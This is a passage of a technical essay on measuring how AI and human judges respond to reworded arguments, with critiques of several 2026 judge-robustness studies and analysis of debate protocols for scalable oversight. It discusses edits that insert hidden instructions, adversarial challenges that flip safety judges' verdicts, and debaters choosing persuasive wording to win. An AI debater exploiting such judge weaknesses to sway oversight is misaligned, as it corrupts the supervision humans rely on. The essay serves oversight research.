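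The software that Dev and colleagues describe, which came out some months before Chen and colleagues' paper, also tests both sides.

Unlike Doddapaneni's students, Chen and colleagues' annotators didn't know which sentence was the original. Chen and colleagues also add a comparison of judges at similar levels of invariance, and they separate coverage from firmness.

### Automatic checks of meaning

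Three people need a long time to read hundreds of edits, so many testers use a model to check whether two texts mean the same thing. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes IBM software that makes 68 kinds of small edit for testing language models, and reports how often Llama-3.3-70B labelled the meaning as unchanged.

| Edits | Judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|
| Layout, such as extra spaces or line breaks | 100% |
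| Conventions, such as curly quotation marks | 100% |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the text | 100% |
| Words, such as typing errors and synonyms | 74% |
| Average of all edits meant to keep the meaning | 67% |
| Average of edits meant to change the task or add hidden instructions | 15% |

The gap between the last two rows shows that the model was not approving everything. Tran attributes some of the low rates to the design of the edits. For example, adding an emotional plea to a question keeps the question but arguably changes the message.

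Tran also wanted a second measure, in case the model was just approving pairs of texts that looked almost identical. Tran considered embedding similarity, which is calculated by turning each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content and comparing the lists. The results largely followed the model's verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57), so this measure added little. Tran instead used edit distance, which measures how much of the text has changed and was less closely related to the verdicts (−0.37).

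Edit distance can show that a text has changed a lot, but not that its meaning has stayed the same. In one of Tran's examples, the software changed the beginning of a question from "What is the capital of France" to "Why did the capital of France", and the model labelled the two questions the same. The edit distance is large enough to rule out near-identical texts, so the pair looks like a success on both measures. A reader would have spotted the mistake at once. The rates also come from only six source texts.

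Some programs instead check whether each text follows from the other. This kind of check did best in *LexFlip* (2026), which tests automatic measures of meaning on legal texts with one word changed, such as the French *doit* ("must") to *peut* ("may"). But *LexFlip* warns that such programs train on examples much like these, so they may recognise the form of the edit without understanding its legal effect. *LexFlip* also relies on its researchers' judgement, not lawyers', that the edits change the law's meaning, and it has no comparison set of harmless paraphrases. In a debate, this kind of check would also miss any hint in the choice of words.

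*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compares automatic checks with human labels. Crowd workers had edited what reviews said about the food or the service, and five other people had labelled the results. For 89 of 529 edits, most labels showed that the intended change hadn't happened. Two AI models checked the same edits, and an edit passed only if both approved.

They rejected 84% of the failed edits and half of the correct ones, which raised the share of correct edits from 83% before the check to 94% of those that passed. They rejected correct edits partly for problems that the human labels didn't cover, such as clumsy writing. Using two models helped a great deal with one kind of planted error, a change of strength. One model alone missed 58–68% of these, while the pair missed at most 18%.

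When edits are easy to produce, losing half of the good ones may be acceptable. A tester should still look at the edits the models rejected, because if the models tend to reject subtle edits, the remaining ones will be easier for the judge too. Automatic checks are therefore best for reducing the number of edits that people have to read.

### Did the judge notice the edit?

A judge may miss even a valid edit. If the verdict stays the same after "the records suggest" becomes "the records show", the judge may have missed the new word, or may have seen it and given it no weight. The tester needs to know which, because a judge who missed the word may need a shorter text or more time, while one who saw it may have a good reason to ignore it.

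Khanbayov and Kurban studied a similar problem with images. In their test, a judge sees a picture and a piece of reasoning that includes one false statement about it, such as that the tallest bar in a chart is blue. They then edit the picture to make the statement true, so the judge's verdict on the reasoning should change. They measure how often it does, then subtract how often it changes when they only save the picture again in a different form.

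A low score might mean that the judge ignores pictures, or that it looks at them but this particular edit had no effect on its reading. The researchers therefore added a second test, which uses only the original picture. The judge scores two pieces of reasoning, one with a true statement about the picture and one with a false statement. A judge that ignored the picture should prefer the true one at most half the time.

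Nine judges were each tested on four sets of images, giving 36 combinations. In six of these, the judge scored below 0.20 on the first test but above 0.50 on the second, so it was evidently using the picture. The clearest case was Llama-3.2-Vision with maps of the United States. It preferred the true statement in all 22 cases, but its verdict didn't follow any of the edits.

Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that these two tests don't show whether a judge failed to see an edit or saw it and then relied on what it had expected to see. They came closer in a further experiment by asking four of the judges directly what the picture showed before and after the edit. With the maps, they found that Llama's average score for the reasoning fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10, but its scores rarely crossed the cut-off that decided the verdict.

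A judge of text can likewise notice something without changing its verdict. Doddapaneni and colleagues saw evaluators correctly describe an error in their explanations but not lower the score.

A tester can check for this by asking a recall question after the judge has given a verdict and a credence: "Did A say that the records *suggest* or *show* that exposed workers fell ill more often?" If the judge answers correctly, the tester then asks, "Does that word tell you anything about the quality of the records?"

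- A judge who gets the first question wrong probably missed the edit.
- A judge who answers "show" and then "no" noticed the word and discounted it. This is reasonable if A always writes "show".
- A judge who answers "show" and then "yes" but whose credence is the same as for the original wording has recognised evidence without using it.

The questions have to come after the verdict, or they will draw the judge's attention to the word. The tester should also allow for guessing. With two possible answers, if 70% of judges are right, roughly 40% knew the answer, because half of the other 60% would guess correctly.

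An AI judge can usually still read the debate when asked about the word, so it can find the word and answer correctly even if it didn't consider the word when reaching its verdict. A wrong answer is more informative, because a judge that can't find the word when asked is unlikely to have used it. The judge's explanation of its verdict, written before the question, is some further evidence, though it may leave out things that affected the verdict.

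Recall questions are useful for neutral edits too. If a judge never noticed that A's sentence had changed, its unchanged verdict is poor evidence that it would not be swayed by the new wording after reading it properly.

### The checks applied to two edits

Suppose a tester wants to make two force-preserving edits to debater A's side of the solvent case. The first swaps A's two premises, so the timing comes before the records. The second adds "As is well known" to the start of a sentence, which then reads "As is well known, records suggest that exposed workers fell ill far more often." The readers' answers in this table are invented.

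| Check | Swap the premises | Add "As is well known" |
|---|---|---|
| Which due shift did the tester record in advance? | Zero | Zero |
| Did anything else in the text change? | No, both sentences are the same | Yes, the phrase adds a claim about what people accept |
| Does the rest of the debate still make sense? | Yes, neither sentence refers back to the other | Yes |
| Does the judge learn the same things from both versions? | Yes, if the judge knows that the order is random | No |
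| What do three blinded readers say? | All three see no difference | Two think the new version is stronger |
| Do readers agree about this kind of edit? | 0.95, above the bar | 0.60, below the bar |
| Can the judge recall the edit? | Ask which premise came first | Ask whether A said that the finding was well known |
| Decision | Use it | Reject it |

A program with a list of such phrases would stop the second edit before any reader saw it. If the edit got through, it could distort the results. Suppose other investigators would accept the finding with probability 0.6 if the solvent is harmful and 0.4 if it is harmless, and the judge believes A's claim that they accept it. If their acceptance is independent of the other evidence, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the judge's credence should rise from 0.75 to 0.82. A regulator whose threshold for acting is 0.8 would then be right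 to change the verdict, but the tester would count the change as a failure of invariance.

The tester could keep the phrase as a force-changing edit and estimate how far it should shift the verdict. To find out whether the judge favours longer sentences, the tester would do better to use "Records suggest that workers who were exposed fell ill far more often than workers who were not." This version spells out a comparison that the original already implies, but it must pass the same checks.

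## Running the test and counting the shifts

Once the edits have passed their checks, the tester must decide what to ask the judge, how many times to ask it, and how many arguments to include.

### Asking for a credence

The judge should give a verdict and a credence in the same reply, and the tester should state the threshold that connects them. In the solvent case, the question might be "How probable is it, from 1% to 99%, that the solvent made the workers ill? Find for A if your answer is above 50%." A judge who answers 60% and then finds for B has misunderstood the scale or isn't using it. The scale leaves out 0% and 100% because their log-odds are infinite.

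*Jagged Judges* describes the drawbacks of three ways to estimate an AI judge's confidence. If the tester asks the judge how confident it is, the answer tends to be too high. Repeating the question many times and counting the answers costs more and has the same bias. The third way is to look up the probability that the model gave to the word "yes" when it wrote its verdict, but many commercial services no longer show these probabilities, and they mean less when a model has reasoned at length before writing the word.

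Overconfidence also distorts shifts. Suppose a judge doubles all its log-odds, so it reports 0.90 when the evidence supports 0.75. If A drops the records, the due shift is −6.0 decibans, but this judge's verdict will shift by −12.0, from 0.90 to 0.36. The judge will seem to have overreacted to one premise, but it exaggerates all the evidence by the same factor. To detect this, a tester can ask the judge questions with known answers and check whether the claims it puts at 90% are true about 90% of the time.

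### Measuring the repeat baseline

To measure the repeat baseline, the tester gives the judge the same text twice under the same conditions. For an AI judge, that means a new conversation with the same model version and settings. For a person, it means leaving the same delay between the two readings as between the original and the edited text.

It is best to repeat both versions, as Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did with AI judges. Suppose a judge finds for A 90% of the time after reading the original wording and 60% of the time after reading the new one. The chances that two verdicts differ are:

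- for two readings of the original, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18
- for two readings of the new wording, 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48
- for one reading of each, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

The average of the two baselines is 0.33, so the rewording adds 0.09. That is the square of 0.3, the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, and the same relation holds for any two probabilities. Over many arguments, the excess over the baseline is therefore the average squared change in the probability of a verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues give a general version for judges with more than two options. They point out that the true excess can't be negative, so a tester learns little from showing that it isn't zero and should ask how large it is.

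A tester who repeats only the original wording would subtract 0.18 and get an excess of 0.24. If the two wordings were swapped, the same tester would subtract 0.48 and get −0.06, which would wrongly suggest that rewording made the judge more consistent.

The excess depends on the square of the shift, so small shifts add little to it. A rewording that raises the probability of a verdict for A from 0.5 to 0.6 on every argument adds only 1 percentage point to the rate of changed verdicts. This is another reason to collect credences.

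### One reader or separate groups

An AI judge can read both versions in separate conversations without remembering the first. People are harder to test, and the tester has to choose between two imperfect designs.

If the same person reads both versions, the tester can see whether that person's verdict reverses. But readers who remember their first verdict may repeat it to be consistent, and readers who notice the edit may guess the purpose of the test. People also probably recognise an identical text more easily than a reworded one, so they may repeat a remembered verdict more often when the text is identical. The baseline would then be too low and the excess too large.

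A long delay between the two versions, such as the seven months in Ulery and colleagues' fingerprint study, makes readers less likely to remember the first, as does a lot of other material in between. The tester should also have half the readers start with the edited version, and ask everyone at the end whether they recognised anything.

Giving each version to a separate group removes the problem of memory, but it can show only whether an edit shifts verdicts or credences on average, not the invariance rate. Suppose 60% of one group finds for A after reading the original and 50% of another group does so after reading the edited version. If everyone had read both, at least 10% would have changed their verdict, but the figure could be as high as 90%, with 50% switching from A to B and 40% from B to A.

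A tester with enough readers can combine the designs. Each reader judges many arguments but sees only one version of each, and other readers see the opposite versions. This gives the average shift for every argument and stops differences between readers from distorting it. Weeks later, a smaller group of the readers returns, and half of them judge the other version of each argument, which gives the rate of individual reversals. The rest judge the identical text again, which gives the baseline rate of reversals when nothing has changed.

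### Using many arguments

Even with a thousand readers, a result based on one argument might not hold for others, because that argument might contain an unusual word or concern a topic on which people are touchy. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for treating the words in their experiments as if they were the only words of interest, and then drawing conclusions about language in general. Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs raised the same objection in 1983 to studies of persuasive messages. The remedy is to treat the arguments, like the readers, as a random sample from a larger population.

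Suppose a rewording shifts credences by an amount that varies from argument to argument with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that individual responses to any one argument vary with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error measures how far the estimated average shift is likely to be from the true one. Its square is

10² / (number of arguments) + 30² / (number of responses)

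| Design | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 arguments, 250 responses each | 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 100 arguments, 10 responses each | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

A tester who used 4 arguments and ignored the variation between them would report a standard error of 0.9 points, less than a fifth of the right figure.

Arguments that share a source also provide less evidence than the same number of independent arguments. *JudgeSense* used 250 items about the relevance of a passage, drawn from only 50 search topics. Recalculating the uncertainty to account for the shared topics changed none of the paper's conclusions. But the study used only five wordings of the instruction for each task and did not treat them as a sample of possible wordings, so its results apply only to those five.

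### Two rates that need each other

A tester can calculate two rates. The invariance rate is the share of force-preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged. Among the edits that should reverse the verdict, the sensitivity rate is the share that change it. An edit that changes the argument's force but shouldn't reverse the verdict counts towards neither rate, so the tester has to assess it by the shift in the judge's credence.

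Neither rate means much alone, because a judge can get a perfect score on either without weighing the argument:

| Judge | Invariance rate | Sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always finds for A | 100% | 0% |
| Changes its verdict after every edit | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Responds correctly | 100% | 100% |

Averaging the rates doesn't help, since the first three judges all average 50%. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a summary score that weights the two rates equally can't distinguish a judge who never changes the verdict from one who always does. Pooling the edits can be worse, because if 900 of 1,000 edits are force-preserving, the judge who always finds for A responds correctly 90% of the time.

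The two rates should at least add up to more than 100%, because a judge that changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit will always score exactly 100%.

A judge can often gain on one rate by losing on the other, so comparing two judges also requires care. Suppose judge X keeps 85% of the verdicts it should keep and changes 60% of those it should change, while judge Y keeps 95% and changes 45%. Y could still be the better judge at X's level of invariance. If both judges give graded scores, the tester can move the threshold that turns Y's scores into verdicts. If this lowers Y's invariance rate to 85% and raises its sensitivity rate to 70%, Y is better than X at that level. This is why Chen and colleagues matched their judges on invariance first. A tester whose threshold is fixed in advance, such as at a regulator's 0.8, can't do this and should report both rates at that threshold.

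### Allowing for edits that failed

Even after careful checks, a few rewordings will have changed the force of an argument. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 18% of rewordings and 11% of exact repeats. The tester estimates that 5% of the rewordings were faulty in this way and that 40% of the faulty ones reversed the verdict. Of 1,000 rewordings, 50 were then faulty and accounted for 20 of the 180 changes. The rate on the clean ones is

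(0.18 − 0.05 × 0.40) / 0.95 = 0.168

or about 16.8%. The excess over the baseline is 5.8 points, compared with 7 points before the correction, and the invariance rate is 83.2%. A judge who responded to nothing but chance would have scored 89%.

Careful readers can estimate the 5% by rechecking a random sample of the approved edits. The 40% can be estimated from how often the judge reverses its verdict after similar edits that clearly change the argument's force. Both figures are uncertain. If the 40% is right, about 24% of the rewordings would have to be faulty to explain the whole excess. If every faulty rewording reversed the verdict, 8% would be enough.

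The number of edits also matters because it affects the margin of error. With 1,000 separate rewordings and 1,000 separate repeats, the uncorrected excess of 7 points would have a margin of about 3 points either way. With 100 of each, the margin would be nearly 10 points, so the tester could not rule out that the rewordings had no effect.

An excess of 5.8 points can also come from very different judges. The rewording might completely reverse one judge's verdict on 5.8% of arguments and leave the rest unchanged, or it might shift another judge's probability of a verdict by 0.24 on every argument (0.24² is about 0.058). Judging each version ten times instead of twice would help distinguish these cases.

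Sensitivity needs the same correction. Suppose a judge changes its verdict after 50% of the edits meant to reverse it, but 10% of those edits were harmless and changed the verdict only 17% of the time. The rate for the edits that should have reversed the verdict is then (0.50 − 0.10 × 0.17) / 0.90, or about 54%.

### Scoring a shift against the due range

For a force-changing edit, the tester can compare the shift in the judge's credence with the range worked out beforehand. For deleting the records, that range was a fall of 3 to 9 decibans. Here are four judges who start at 0.75 and find for A if their credence is above 0.5:

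| Credence after the deletion | Shift in decibans | Verdict | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −5.6 | Changes | Within the range |
| 0.70 | −1.1 | Stays | Underreaction |
| 0.15 | −12.3 | Changes | Overreaction |
| 0.80 | +1.2 | Stays | Wrong direction |

A tester who looked only at the verdicts would group the judge at 0.15 with the one who responded correctly, and would miss the difference between a judge who gave the records too little weight and one who became more confident without them. The tester should report the three faults separately, because they can cancel out in an average and probably have different causes. For example, underreaction may mean the judge missed the edit, while a shift in the wrong direction may mean the judge misread which side the evidence supported.

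A judge's credences vary by chance, as its verdicts do. Suppose its answers about the same text have a standard deviation of 1.5 decibans. The difference between two single answers then has a standard deviation of 2.1, so an observed shift of −1.1 is not good evidence of underreaction when −3.0 would have been acceptable. If the tester averages ten answers for each version, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.7 decibans, and the same shortfall of 1.9 would be hard to attribute to chance.

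### Rewording the instruction for 25 judges

*JudgeSense*, the largest of three studies from 2026 that used a repeat baseline, used 25 AI judges and 880 items. It reworded the instruction to the judge, not the text being judged. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another whether it was "accurate". All but one of the judges ran at a temperature of zero.

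The table shows how many more verdicts changed after a rewording than on repeats, averaged over judges.

| Task | Judges | Excess over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Pick the better of two answers | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | 24 | 3.4 points |

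Much of the first figure comes from the five-rating scale, which gives a judge more ways to contradict itself. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the excess fell to 7.4 points.

After seeing one judge's results, the researchers decided that an excess below 2 points would be too small to matter. All four averages are above 2 points. But seven of the judges came from one company, and models from the same company may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, the researchers could be confident only that the first two averages exceeded 2 points.

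Some judges are missing from the table because Bellibatlu and colleagues chose not to interpret a result if the judge agreed with itself on less than 90% of repeats. Noise can make a judge look insensitive to wording. A rewording that takes the probability of a verdict from 1 to 0 contributes 1 to the excess, but only 0.36 if noise pulls those probabilities in to 0.8 and 0.2.

When agent software sent Claude Haiku 4.5 items in batches of fifty, its verdicts on the coherence task changed after 44% of rewordings, up from 21% when it was queried directly. But the excess over the baseline, which is how often verdicts change on repeats, fell from 20.6 points to 12.4 because the baseline rose to 32%. A tester should therefore report the baseline with the excess, and test a judge in the software that will run it.

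Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions asked for the same judgement, so some of the excess may come from faulty rewordings. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew, one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, so judges who understood it looked unstable. That version also always put the correct answer first when judges compared two, so a judge who always answered "A" seemed perfectly stable and accurate.

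### Rewriting a safety policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested both invariance and sensitivity. The judges read a record of what an AI agent had done and decided whether it was safe under a written policy. The researchers changed the policy but not the record.

The rewrites meant to be neutral changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original policy on six points: how strongly the rules bind, which actions they cover, which exceptions apply, who has to justify an action, what the verdict should be in case of doubt, and how serious a risk has to be. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators thought it preserved all six. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers had a model rewrite the others until they passed too.

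Some of the published examples may not meet this demanding standard. The original clause reads, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." In the version with the exception in front, sharing is "acceptable" once someone has verified the authorisation. The original forbids sharing without verified authorisation, but it doesn't imply that such authorisation is always enough. The version with synonyms replaces "authorization" with "consent", which may have to come from a different person. It is also unclear how many rewrites the annotators saw. The paper mentions 500 pairs, but three neutral rewrites for each of 500 cases would make 1,500.

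For the baseline, the researchers ran each judge three times on the same prompt at temperature zero. They also gave the judges a strict and a lenient version of the policy, expecting verdicts to change from "unsafe" to "safe". The second column in this table is the sum of the baseline and the excess.

| Judge | Changed after neutral rewrites | Changed on repeats | Excess | Changed from strict to lenient | In the expected direction |
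|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% | 122 of 123 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% | 141 of 141 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% | 70 of 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% | 64 of 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% | 118 of 118 |

The first three judges changed their verdicts about equally often after neutral rewrites, but by these figures noise accounts for most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes and less than half of Gemini's. The researchers' software also couldn't read 153 of Gemini's answers to rewritten policies. If those count as changed verdicts, Gemini's excess rises from 7.6 to 26.6 points, so a tester should decide in advance how to count unreadable answers.

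The baseline may be too high for the noisier judges. On one of the two sets of cases, GPT-5.4-mini had an excess of −2.9 points, which was significantly below zero. Weng and colleagues attribute this to more noise in that set, but more noise should raise both the rewrite rate and the baseline. Another possible explanation is that they compared the verdict on each rewrite with the majority verdict from the three repeats, but measured the baseline by comparing single repeats with each other. A majority varies less than a single verdict. If a judge says "safe" 90% of the time, a new reading of the same text will differ from the majority of three about 12% of the time, but from another single reading 18% of the time. If they did this, the right baseline for GPT-5.4-mini is between 3.4% and 6.8%, and its excess is between 1.1 and 4.5 points.

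When the policy changed from strict to lenient, almost all the verdicts that changed did so in the expected direction, which Weng and colleagues take as a sign that the judges do read the policy. But too many verdicts may have changed. The cases came from a dataset in which people had labelled each case under both a strict and a lenient standard. Even where the two labels agreed, the four smaller judges changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts. If the labels are right and the policies match the standards behind them, none of those verdicts should have changed. The policies may differ more than the standards do, though, since under the strict policy the judge is to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and under the lenient one it is to lean towards "safe".

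The researchers combine their results into a single score from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 0.54, which they label "fragile". It had no excess after neutral rewrites and a perfect record on direction. It lost points only because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases after neutral rewrites, a figure with no baseline subtracted. In the samples for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two-thirds of the cases were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were neutral. With the same mix, evenly spread noise would put 40% of the changes in that group, so 31% gives no reason to call this judge fragile.

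### When someone argues back

The third study, *Jagged Judges*, also tested what happens when someone disputes a judge's verdict. After each of the nine models had given a verdict, the researchers sent it a challenge and continued for up to ten turns. These are the average shares of verdicts that differed from the first one:

| Challenge | Yes/no tasks, turn 1 | Yes/no tasks, turn 10 | 1–5 scales, turn 1 | 1–5 scales, turn 10 |
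|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| A counterargument from a supposed expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Arguments from three supposed reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| A model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

On the 1–5 scales, a rating usually had to move by at least two places to count, which partly explains the lower rates.

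The study's summary gives higher figures. Its range of 25–71% for verdicts changed under fixed challenges matches only the results for the three supposed reviewers on yes/no tasks. A counterargument alone changed 2.2% to 44.3% of verdicts, depending on the task. The summary's 62–91% for the adaptive model counts a verdict as changed if any one of three persuading models succeeded. The many borderline items probably raised the rates too. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, a counterargument changed 12.6% of verdicts instead of 17.9%.

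None of these rates measures how often judges were at fault, because a counterargument adds premises and its due shift is usually not zero. Suppose a counterargument has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 for the judge's original answer. A judge with a credence of 0.6 in that answer should fall to 0.43 and change its verdict, while a judge at 0.9 should fall to 0.82 and keep it. Nobody can tell how many of the changes were due without estimating each counterargument's strength.

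The case for a fault is stronger when the judge changes its verdict after "Are you sure?", because that question gives hardly any evidence if the person asks it after every verdict. But the judge didn't know the person always asks, and someone who asks only after spotting a mistake would be giving a useful hint. Repeating the same question or argument ten times should add very little after the first time. Even so, the fair comparison would be with a conversation of the same length in which someone neutrally asks the judge to restate its verdict.

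The expert and the reviewers were invented, but the judge had no way of knowing this. The researchers used the same prepared arguments with and without the expert, so the difference between those two rows suggests how much the claim of expertise added, which was about 2 points on yes/no tasks. A judge who believed in the expert might reasonably have moved further.

The researchers also sorted the changes by whether they moved towards or away from the correct answer. With fixed challenges, 56–63% moved away from it, and with the adaptive model, 70% did. Because most changes were for the worse, the challenges made the judges less accurate overall. For example, if 20 of 100 yes/no verdicts change, 12 for the worse and 8 for the better, the judge ends up with 4 fewer correct verdicts.

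The shifts alone don't show whether the judges reasoned badly. Every counterargument opposed the first verdict, so a judge who started out right heard a new argument only for the wrong answer. Some of those arguments may have been good enough to justify a change.

The share of harmful changes also depends on how often the first verdicts were right. If 75% were right and the challenges reversed right and wrong verdicts equally often, 75% of the changes would be harmful. A harmful share of 60% would then mean that wrong verdicts were twice as likely to change as right ones, so the judges could tell good challenges from bad ones to some extent, even though they lost accuracy overall. If only half the first verdicts were right, the same 60% would mean that right verdicts were more likely to change than wrong ones.

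Challenges improved judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount in 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of challenge. The researchers conclude that challenges made judges less accurate in the other 57, but the absence of a significant improvement doesn't show that accuracy fell in each of them.

A tester could separate the effect of a counterargument from the effect of pressure by varying when judges see it. Some judges would see it as part of the original debate, and others would see it as a challenge after giving a verdict. If both groups know that the tester chose the counterargument in advance and would have presented it whatever the verdict, they have the same evidence and should end with the same credence. Any difference beyond the repeat baseline would then be a fault, whichever answer is correct.

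## What the results mean for debate as a way to supervise AI

In most edit tests, the judge reads a whole text and gives one verdict on it. In the mathematical theory of debate, the human judge has much less to do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI model that drafts long contracts. Having experts check every line of every draft would cost too much, so two AI debaters argue until they reach a disputed passage, and people judge only that passage. The amount they have to judge does not grow with the length of the contract. A lot therefore depends on each answer, and on any wording that can sway it.

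### The judge as a source of random answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, writes the human judge as a function:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. Each question therefore has a fixed probability of getting a "yes", and the judge's answer is a random draw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the draws are independent, even when the same question is repeated. This assumption fits a new conversation with an AI model, or a new person from a large pool, better than it fits one person who remembers an earlier answer.

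In this model, chance variation in the judge's answers mainly means asking the same question many times to find the probability behind them. Repetition doesn't remove the effect of wording, because a question in the model is a string of text. Two wordings of one question therefore count as two questions, and the judge may answer them differently.

The judge's answers also define what counts as correct. The theorems compare the result of a debate with the result of a much longer procedure in which people could have judged every step. If the wording of a step misleads the judge, it misleads the judge in the longer procedure too, so a debate can satisfy the theorems and still reach a false conclusion.

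### The K-Lipschitz condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their protocol with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to leave out studies with clear flaws. Debater A carries out the review and, for each study, states the probability that a person would find such a flaw. Debater B can stop the debate at any step that looks wrong. If B disputes one of these probabilities, people judge whether the study is flawed, and A wins if the share who say it is flawed is close enough to the probability A stated.

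Small differences in the judge's answers could add up over many steps. The researchers therefore require the whole procedure to be K-Lipschitz, which means that for any other judge we might substitute,

change in the probability of a final "yes" < K × largest change in the probability of any one answer

This applies to wording if the second judge is the same person reading every question in a different wording. If the new wording moves each answer's probability by up to 0.02 and K is 10, the final probability can move by up to 0.2. The theory requires the probability of a final "yes" to be above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.55 would leave the procedure without a reliable answer.

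K depends on how the procedure combines the answers. Suppose it uses ten questions and outputs "yes" only if all ten answers are "yes". If the probability of each "yes" drops from 1 to 0.98, the probability of a final "yes" drops to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, which is close to the limit. If the procedure instead picks one of the ten questions at random and repeats its answer, the final probability drops by only 0.02.

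A large K also requires more human answers, because the number needed to settle a dispute grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol and a K of 10, the judges would have to answer the disputed question about two billion times, which makes the protocol impractical as written. The same constants make A lose if its figure is off by more than about 1/6,000. An honest A would therefore lose if rewording the question after A's prediction shifted the judges' answers by 0.02, so the judges have to see exactly the text that A made its prediction about.

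### Stable arguments

In a different kind of debate, A breaks a claim into subclaims, the debaters pick one, and A breaks that one down too. If A is dishonest, it can hide a mistake where nobody can find it. For example, A can argue that a huge number is prime by splitting the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that the number is not prime, but finding a factor might take impossibly long, so B can't say which subclaim is false.

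*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that B find the mistake. B gives a probability for each subclaim, and A has to say where B's figure is too high or too low. If A can't locate the mistake either, A gains little. But B can also spread small doubts over a true argument, so an honest A needs an argument that can withstand them.

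The researchers call such an argument stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × e, however the errors coincide. (They corrected this definition in July 2026, after finding a mistake in an earlier preprint.)

Suppose A claims that most of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 of them do. Reversing any 15 of the 60 would leave 45 on each side, and A would no longer have a majority. If we pick the 15 at random, each supporting study has only a 1/4 chance of being wrong, yet the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one error is enough to remove the majority, so ρ is 50. For a proof with 90 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 90.

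This number is the same as the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. A sensitive block is a set of answers that, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight we can give the blocks when the weights of those containing any one answer add up to at most 1. In the first example, the blocks are the sets of 15 supporting studies. Each study belongs to a quarter of these sets, so if we weight them equally, the total weight can be at most 4.

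*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in its debate rules. B may object that A's argument is too sensitive, in which case A loses. Otherwise, B picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If A's claim of a majority is false, at least 15 of the 60 supposed supporters must be false too, so B has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one.

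After three such levels, B's chance of catching A in a single debate is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give B a 95% chance of catching A at least once. Checking every final subclaim would mean asking about 729,000 subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that any method that can only question the judge needs at least roughly ρ^d questions, where d is the number of levels.

### Combining stability with the effect of wording

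K and ρ describe how a debate's conclusion depends on the judge's answers, but not how those answers depend on wording, which an edit test measures. To find out how much wording can affect the conclusion, a tester needs K and ρ as well as the edit test's results.

Suppose edit tests show that a style of wording makes each of the judge's answers wrong 1% of the time. Multiplying by ρ gives the highest possible chance that the conclusion is wrong:

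| Argument | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies agree | 4 | 4% |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 50 | 50% |
| All 90 steps of a proof hold | 90 | 90% |
| Three levels, each with a ρ of 4 | 64 | 64% |

Errors reach these limits only if they coincide in the worst way. If they were independent, the chance of 15 wrong answers among the 60 studies would be less than one in a trillion. But a debater who describes every study with the same misleading phrase may mislead the judge about many of them at once. A tester should therefore check whether a phrase that misleads a judge about one subclaim also misleads that judge about the others.

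The protocols with stable arguments also assume a judge who always gives the same answer to the same text. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of true subclaims, an honest A would almost certainly lose at least one of 190 debates. A single loss would then not show that A was dishonest, so a tester would have to compare how often honest and dishonest debaters lose.

### When a debater picks the wording that wins

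The K-Lipschitz condition depends on the largest change in the judge's answers, while edit tests usually report the average change over rewordings that weren't chosen to win the debate. Training rewards a debater for finding the most effective rewordings.

Suppose an argument has many wordings with equal force, and the probability that the judge finds for A varies between them with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the variation follows a bell curve, A can expect to gain this much by using the best wording it finds:

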